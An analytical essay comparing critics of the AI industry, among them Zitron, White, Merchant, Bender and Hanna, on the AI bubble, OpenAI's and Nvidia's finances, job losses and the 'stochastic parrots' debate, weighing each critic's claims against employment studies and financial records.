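White wrote that nobody could build "a hundred-billion-dollar industry" on a technology that was only kind of useful. Zitron has since put the industry's 2026 revenue at barely $100 billion, in Where's Your Ed At's *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble 3.0*. He meant the figure as a criticism, and it is small compared with the industry's capital expenditure. But even by his count, the industry has reached the size White thought impossible, most likely because the tools became more than kind of useful. Her complaints about labor and deepfakes don't depend on the tools being weak, though her judgment that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits partly does.

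### Wikipedia and the AI companies

White's next long essay on AI, *Wait, not like that* (March 2025), is about people who publish under free licenses, which let anyone reuse their work. They include Wikipedia's editors and many photographers and programmers, some of whom were dismayed when AI companies trained models on their work. White sympathizes but thinks the usual defenses are mistakes. A stricter license is unlikely to help, because the companies already train on works with all rights reserved. Paywalls and CAPTCHAs also keep out the readers these people wanted to reach. White doesn't mind if a child learns from ChatGPT how carbon dioxide traps heat and the explanation came from Wikipedia.

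White calls the relationship between AI companies and Wikipedia "vampiric" and worries that the companies will kill their own source. Their programs copy so many pages that Wikipedia has to pay for more bandwidth and for engineers to handle the traffic. Most chatbots also don't tell users where an answer came from, so those users never visit the site and don't become editors or donors.

Her remedy is to make the companies pay and give credit. Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, already sells AI companies a separate high-volume feed, and White suggests that contributors could bargain collectively, as unions do. This is more practical than most of what Zitron proposes. Zitron has also accused the industry of theft, while White thinks it is probably best if American courts allow training as "fair use", an exception to copyright that permits some copying without consent.

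### Zitron on crypto

Zitron criticized crypto before he had his own podcast. He discussed its problems, and how reporters covered them, in *Tech Media Needs to Do Better on Crypto and Elon Musk*, an episode of Paris Marx's podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*. White also appeared on the show, in the episode *Web3 is Not Going Great*, to discuss the theft of funds from the crypto game Axie Infinity and a *New York Times* guide to crypto that she thought was flawed.

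Zitron returned in March 2024, just after starting *Better Offline*, for the conversation that The Nation published. He told Marx that technology companies had kept many of their promises until the mid-2010s, and credited them with streaming and Google Docs. In 2021, they sold the public crypto and the metaverse, which he called the first "outright con on consumers" he had seen from the industry. When the same people began promoting AI, he wanted to know what it would do.

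That was a reasonable question in early 2024. It gave grounds for suspicion but wasn't evidence about AI, since people who oversold one product may still have a good one later. White saw this risk in her own thinking and ran tests. Zitron said that AI didn't do much more for a consumer than Apple's voice assistant Siri had done five to seven years earlier.

On August 19, 2024, White (2024) posted that an episode of Zitron's podcast *Better Offline* with Cory Doctorow and Brian Merchant was one of the best podcast episodes she had heard in a long time. Her post doesn't show that she and Zitron have been guests on each other's platforms.

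### FTX, Enron and OpenAI's revenue

By 2026 Zitron was comparing AI companies to two famous frauds. One was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that secretly let a trading firm with the same owner use billions of dollars of its customers' deposits. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, FTX couldn't pay and went bankrupt. A jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

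Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, used more elaborate methods, which Zitron explains in *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*. Enron booked the revenue it hoped to earn over a long contract as if it had already earned it. In 2000, for instance, it signed a 20-year deal with the video rental chain Blockbuster to stream films. The deal ended after a year, but Enron had already reported it as profitable. The company also sold bad assets to entities that its finance chief controlled, which hid its debts and produced artificial profits.

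In spring 2026 OpenAI announced that it was taking in $2 billion a month. Zitron suspected that part of this was usage it had given away. He wrote that he had no proof but "would bet" that OpenAI counted free tokens as revenue and then counted them again as marketing expenses. (Tokens here are the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill usage. They have nothing to do with crypto.)

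The Argument objects that this would be a straightforward crime, and that Zitron should admit how far he had moved from the business case he made in 2024. It also finds his reasoning circular. If the revenue is fake, the company can't pay for its data centers, so the building plans must also be a pretense, and anyone who believes them comes under suspicion. This reasoning offers little to a reader who thinks the companies are probably honest but reckless.

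The audited accounts that Zitron published in June allow a rough test. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives revenue of $13.07 billion and sales and marketing costs of $5.73 billion. Under the scheme he described, every dollar of fake revenue would also appear as a dollar of marketing. Even on the absurd assumption that the entire marketing budget was fake, OpenAI would have had more than $7 billion of real sales. The accounts cover 2025, so they can't settle what OpenAI did the following spring. Audits can also fail, as Enron's did, but Zitron has offered no evidence that these auditors missed anything.

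Nick Heer made the comparison in June in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a post on his blog, Pixel Envy. The post quotes Zitron from April, when he called $13 billion for 2025 "very unlikely" and said OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be misleading investors. Heer thinks Zitron built a fictional story on figures he had misread. He also scolds Reuters and others for reporting the leaked accounts without crediting Zitron, who had found them.

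### Why Nvidia is not Enron

Zitron was more careful with Nvidia. In a memo leaked in November 2025, the chip maker denied resembling Enron or Lucent, a telecommunications company that had lent its customers money to buy its equipment. Zitron mocked the memo in a newsletter on December 8 and a three-part *Better Offline* series, but he wrote that he did not think Nvidia was committing fraud. He also checked a popular article that accused the company of a $610 billion fraud, and found that it cited statements a supplier had never made and got Nvidia's inventory wrong.

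He found Lucent a closer match. In 1998 it agreed to a $2 billion equipment and financing deal with Winstar, a young company building a wireless network. Lucent's sales looked excellent for a while, but in November 2000 it admitted it had improperly recorded $125 million of them. Winstar went bankrupt the following April, after missing $75 million in interest payments to Lucent.

Nvidia takes less of the risk itself. It invests in companies such as CoreWeave, which buy its chips and rent them out, and it promised to buy up to $6.3 billion of computing that CoreWeave couldn't sell. Lenders see this promise and lend CoreWeave money, which it spends on more Nvidia chips.

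In *The Hater's Guide To NVIDIA (Part 2)*, from summer 2026, Zitron quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on the arrangement: "If we didn't help CoreWeave exist, they would not exist." Zitron repeats that he knows of no fraud, and now prefers a comparison with GE Capital, the finance arm that General Electric used to help customers buy its equipment.

The money also reaches Nvidia indirectly. Investors fund OpenAI, which rents computing from cloud companies, which buy Nvidia's chips. Where's Your Ed At's *The OpenAI Bubble* quotes a quarterly report in which Nvidia estimates that one AI company contributed a "meaningful amount" of Nvidia's revenue this way. Zitron believes the company is OpenAI.

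The strongest part of the comparison with earlier busts is that sales depend on investors' money. If investors stop paying, sales will fall, even if no one has committed a crime. Zitron goes further and suggests that millions of Nvidia's newest chips are sitting in warehouses. He searched public announcements and had trouble finding one million of the six million chips that Nvidia said it had shipped. This is weak evidence, because companies have no duty to announce where they put their chips.

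### Election money and paying customers

AI companies have also copied the crypto industry's approach to elections. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and others put $50 million into Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates who favor light regulation. They were drawing on the success of crypto's spending in the 2024 elections, and White's Follow the Crypto tracks spending of this kind. By the end of June, the two largest AI funds had spent at least $44 million on 40 congressional candidates, according to *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), a CNBC analysis posted on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. But the money comes from rival camps, only one of which wants rapid development, according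 to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

The comparison with crypto is weakest when it comes to customers. White says people bought tokens because they hoped to sell them for more. Someone who subscribes to ChatGPT gets nothing if OpenAI's value doubles, so the subscription itself has to be worth the price. Jon Bateman told Zitron that he used ChatGPT for questions too involved for a web search but not worth paying a professional to answer, such as how to handle his taxes after getting married. The Argument's writer pays $100 a month for Claude, which has found missing books for a school library and worked out which soccer club practices near her home.

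Zitron replies that much of the business spending is a fad. In his bubble guide, he says that companies used up a year's AI budget in a few months once they had to pay for each token, and that they are now setting limits. Some of them surely wasted money, but companies that cap their spending are still customers.

AI could be a bubble even though it has real customers. The Argument estimates that American companies pay programmers and software testers about $250 billion a year, and doubts that coding alone could justify all the planned data centers if AI stopped improving. An AI crash might also spread further than FTX's did. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* rejects Zitron's claim that AI companies lose money on each sale, but warns that OpenAI's failure could bring down the global economy because its deals, worth around $1.4 trillion, have tied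 it to some of the world's largest companies.

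## Brian Merchant, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna on work and power

Brian Merchant, a former technology columnist at the *Los Angeles Times*, writes about people who say they have lost their jobs because of the AI boom. He named his newsletter after his 2023 history of the Luddites, *Blood in the Machine*.

The Luddites were English textile workers who began breaking machines in 1811. People now use the name for anyone who dislikes new technology. Merchant considers this unfair because many Luddites had worked with machines all their lives. They objected to owners who used machines to make shoddy goods, replace skilled workers with untrained ones (often children) and cut pay. They often sent an owner a warning letter first and tended to spare the machines of owners who paid the customary rates. In 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death.

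Merchant thinks employers now use generative AI in much the same way. He argues that executives decide to spend less on staff and use AI as the means or the excuse. His argument can apply even if the technology is good. The textile machines worked, and people bought the cloth. Industrialization eventually made workers much richer, which is the usual objection to this argument, but by many estimates real wages in Britain grew little until about the 1840s, too late for most of the Luddites.

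In 2025 Merchant asked readers how AI had affected their work and began publishing their answers in a series called "AI Killed My Job". He has run accounts from tech workers, translators, artists and copywriters. Some translators say that agencies that used to pay them to translate now pay them less to correct machine translations.

Testimony like this shows clearly how a job gets worse, and it can reveal losses that employment statistics miss, such as a freelancer's falling rates. It can't show how common the losses are, because people whose jobs are fine have little reason to write to a series with that name. Workers also may not know why they lost their jobs. They hear the manager's explanation but don't see the accounts, and a company that blames AI may have cut jobs because it lost customers. Merchant also names AI as the cause in the title, although he argues that executives cut the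 jobs.

### "AI" as a sales pitch

In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna (2025) argue that the term "AI" helps executives make such cuts. They call it a marketing term for several kinds of automation: making decisions (about bail or loans), classifying things such as photos, recommending films or products, transcribing or translating, and generating text and images. Selling all of these under one name may lead someone impressed by a chatbot to trust software that decides who gets welfare benefits.

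One of their examples is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his two young daughters in January 2020. The police had used software to search 49 million photos for a match to a thief on a surveillance video, and it picked out his driver's license photo. The detectives admitted their mistake only when Williams held the picture from the video next to his face.

The advice to ask what a system automates is useful. In *Taking on the AI Con* (Hendrix, 2025), Bender suggests checking whether the input contains enough information to produce the output. A recording of speech contains the information needed for a transcript, but a photo of a face can't show whether someone is a criminal. The claim that "AI" names no coherent set of technologies is harder to defend now that a single model can transcribe speech, translate it, describe a photo and write an essay.

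Chatbots are central to their argument because people readily imagine a mind behind fluent text. Bender had been working on this problem for years. In a 2020 paper with Alexander Koller, she imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns the patterns in the islanders' messages well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. When the other islander meets a bear and asks how to fight it off with sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

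The better-known image comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Bender wrote in 2021 with Timnit Gebru and two other researchers. "Stochastic" means governed by probability. Unreplug's *One Stochastic Parrot Is Harmless* quotes the definition, in which a language model is "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender says that she and her co-authors worried about readers who wouldn't know that a machine had produced the text. She was surprised that so many people were happy to read text they knew came from a machine.

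Bender and Hanna think stories of doom help companies sell AI as much as promises do. Their book opens with a Senate forum in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI would kill us all. Answers ranged from 0 to 90%. In their view, such numbers make AI look powerful and distract from people it has already harmed, such as Williams.

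But a warning can help a company's sales and still be true, and some of the people giving it have nothing to sell. Two of the guests at that forum, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, are academics. On KQED, Hanna supported the argument by saying that the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity, works at OpenAI, but he had left in 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Gary Marcus's position, that some of the talk is salesmanship but the risks still need a regulator, seems more defensible.

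Bender and Hanna answer hype with jokes, a tactic they call "ridicule as praxis". It began in 2022, when they mocked a long blog post by a Google executive on a livestream, in the style of a television comedy whose characters talk over bad science fiction films. They expected to need an hour, but it took three sessions, and the series became their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. In their book they suggest replacing "AI" with a sillier name, such as "mathy maths".

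Hanna told KQED that hype works through the fear of being left behind, and jokes make that fear easier to resist. Bender said the show also reaches people who feel like the only doubter in their office. However, ridicule is a poor way to find out which claims are true, because a show that looks for the most absurd claims will rarely discuss the most accurate ones. *New Scientist* called the book one-sided.

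### Bad software and lost jobs

Zitron is also fond of ridicule and uses the word "con". In "The AI Job Loss Con", a June 2025 monologue on *Better Offline*, he described news coverage of AI job losses as propaganda for OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs. Zitron doubts that AI is replacing many workers, because he doesn't think it can do their work.

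Bender and Hanna agree that such forecasts advertise the product. In November 2025 they devoted an episode to a report in which Senate Democrats, using ChatGPT, estimated that automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. Still, Hanna told Hendrix that AI won't take your job but will make it worse. Some people now have to babysit a chatbot, while others lose a staff job and return as gig workers. Bender told KQED that AI was "a very useful excuse" for layoffs that companies already wanted. In August 2026, she and Hanna said in *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* that chief executives who blame layoffs on AI are distracting attention from discrimination and the spread of gig work.

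A made-up example shows how both sides can be right. A company pays ten copywriters $60,000 a year each. It dismisses six, keeps four at $50,000 each to edit a chatbot's text, and buys each of the four a $200-a-month subscription. Wages fall from $600,000 to $200,000, and the software costs $9,600 a year. Even if worse copy costs the company $100,000 in lost profit, it is about $290,000 better off.

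Six people have lost their jobs and four have taken a pay cut, which is what Merchant objects to. Zitron's objection is about the AI company's finances, because it has received less than $10,000 and may have spent more than that on computing. If AI was only an excuse for the job and pay cuts, the company may have received even less.

A crash would settle Zitron's complaint, because investors would stop paying for data centers that can't earn back their cost. It would do much less for the copywriters. If the subsidies end, as Zitron expects, and subscriptions become ten times as expensive, the employer would still save about $200,000 a year. If the chatbot's maker goes bankrupt, the employer can switch to a model that anyone can download and run. A recession would also make it harder for the six to find other work.

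A crash might still help some workers. If managers bought AI because they were afraid of missing out, falling share prices could end that fear. Bender and Hanna also want to prevent the next bubble, and in June 2026 they discussed how to resist a government bailout when this one bursts. But their main remedy is organized labor. Hanna cites the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which lasted 148 days and won limits on the use of AI. In 2024 Zitron proposed giving power back to the people who build things, which would help engineers more than translators.

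### What the employment data show

When Hanna told Hendrix that AI was making jobs worse, she cited a Danish survey of 25,000 workers. The survey appears to be the one in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard. The paper is also among the references for the episode of Bender and Hanna's *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* on the Senate report. It is one of the best studies on the subject because the economists didn't have to rely on what workers said about their pay.

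Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed people in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, including software developers, journalists, accountants and customer support workers. They ran the survey in late 2023 and again in 2024, covering 7,000 workplaces, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. They compared how pay and hours changed for workers who used chatbots and for similar workers who didn't. They also compared workplaces that encouraged the tools with workplaces that didn't.

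They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time. Chatbots created new tasks for roughly 8% of workers, such as teachers who checked whether students had used them.

These results support Zitron's view of the period up to 2024. They also count against any claim that employers were already widely using chatbots to cut pay, at least in Denmark, where unions are strong. They support Hanna's account less than she suggested. She said the study found either no real gain in productivity or a gain outweighed by new tasks, but the average worker did save some time. The study also can't confirm that jobs got worse, because earnings and hours don't measure job quality.

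The Danish study provides little evidence about the people in Merchant's series. Its 11 occupations did not include translators or illustrators, many of whom are freelancers and so do not appear in employers' payroll records. The study also covers only the first two years of ChatGPT, before AI agents could carry out long tasks by themselves.

American data suggest that the first people to lose out may be those who never get hired. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues, used records from the largest US payroll company. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. The study adjusted for shocks that hit a whole company, but other causes, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom, are hard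 to rule out. If the finding is right, Zitron was too dismissive in June 2025. It would also count against Hanna's claim that AI wouldn't take people's jobs.

### Whether a parrot can do the work

The most common objection to Bender and Hanna is that they understate what the models can do. In a November 2024 lecture, Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers (*Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, The Student Life).

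Taken literally, this is wrong. Chance can't explain Claude's part in the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even though a skilled mathematician guided the model and a proof checker tested every step. Bender may have been making Marcus's point that a likely sentence can still be false, which was a fair criticism of GPT-3. But companies now also train models by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, so in those fields training selects partly for correctness. Current chatbots will also readily explain what to do about a bear, which Bender's octopus could not.

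Some skeptics of the industry have reservations too. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who doubts AI's economic promises and was a guest on Zitron's podcast in July 2024, rejects the "stochastic parrots" framing. The notes to Bender and Hanna's episode of November 2, 2026 list his rejection under "Fresh AI Hell", their regular collection of bad news.

Bender replies that producing the right words is different from meaning something by them. She defended that position in a public debate with OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, which the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* describes. She also complains of "citations to the future", her phrase for excusing a product's faults by pointing to what a later version will do. That objection was a good answer to promises made in 2023, but it doesn't apply to results achieved since then.

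The two have mostly responded to those results by questioning OpenAI's conduct. Their notes from August and September 2026 link to an article in which experts accuse the company of research misconduct in mathematics, and to a statement by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, which they describe as about OpenAI "trying to take credit for his work". These are serious complaints about credit, but they don't show that the model can't do mathematics. In May 2026 the pair also disputed the claim that AI makes programmers far more productive.

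Bender has a better argument, which doesn't depend on the models being wrong. Someone who looks up a medical question with an ordinary search engine might find a hospital's page, a celebrity doctor's page and a forum for patients. They learn which sources to trust and may meet people with the same illness. Someone who gets an answer from a chatbot loses both opportunities, even when the answer is accurate. Likewise, she says, teachers don't assign essays to keep up the world's supply of essays. But Bender also says she sees no reasonable uses for chatbots like ChatGPT, which is much harder to accept, because many people have questions that no forum or hospital page answers.

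Hanna's assurance that AI won't take your job depends on the software doing the work badly, so better models weaken it. They also strengthen Merchant's argument, because an employer with a good substitute for its staff has more power over them.

### The podcasts and OpenAI's business model

Merchant has appeared with Zitron and with Bender and Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*. On August 7, 2024, he and Cory Doctorow, who coined "enshittification" for the way online platforms get worse, joined Zitron in a Los Angeles studio. In *Enzittification with Cory Doctorow & Brian Merchant* (Zitron, 2024), the three talked for nearly two hours about how the technology industry had turned away from innovation and what people could do about it. This is the episode that White praised.

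There is no record of Bender or Hanna appearing on Zitron's podcast, *Better Offline*, or of Zitron appearing on theirs, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. Neither woman appears in *Better Offline*'s episode list for April to September 2024, or in twenty of its episodes from April to August 2026. Zitron does not appear in *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*'s episode list for January 2025 to February 2026, or in its episodes from May to November 2026. *Media*, Bender's selected list of her appearances, includes dozens of podcasts but not *Better Offline*. It does include *Tech Won't Save Us*, where Zitron and White have both been guests. These sources don't rule out a visit to *Better Offline* in 2025, when Bender and Hanna were promoting their book.

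Merchant's work comes closest to Zitron's in a report he wrote for the AI Now Institute, a research group, on how OpenAI planned to make money. He discussed it with Bender and Hanna in *AGI Funny Business (Model)* (2024), an episode recorded on December 2. The three read aloud from news stories from December 2015, when Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI as a nonprofit whose work the world would freely own.

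Merchant sees that announcement as a business move. Musk had quarreled with one of Google's founders over AI, and a nonprofit that would protect humanity from a single dominant AI was also a hedge against Google. Altman, who was not yet famous, gained by appearing next to Musk. The reporters asked few hard questions. Merchant, then an editor at the technology site Motherboard, accepts some of the blame for such coverage.

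For years, OpenAI's plan for making money was to build AGI. In 2019 Altman told an audience that the company had no idea how it would generate revenue. He said that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn investors a return. Zitron asks whether OpenAI can ever pay its bills, while Merchant explains why investors kept funding it before it knew how it would make money.

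OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in the year after the report came out, so the company clearly has customers as well as a story. But its infrastructure deals total more than a hundred times its 2025 revenue, and they make sense only if AI becomes far more valuable. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Anyone who invests on that promise is betting that employers will pay for software to do work they now pay people to do.
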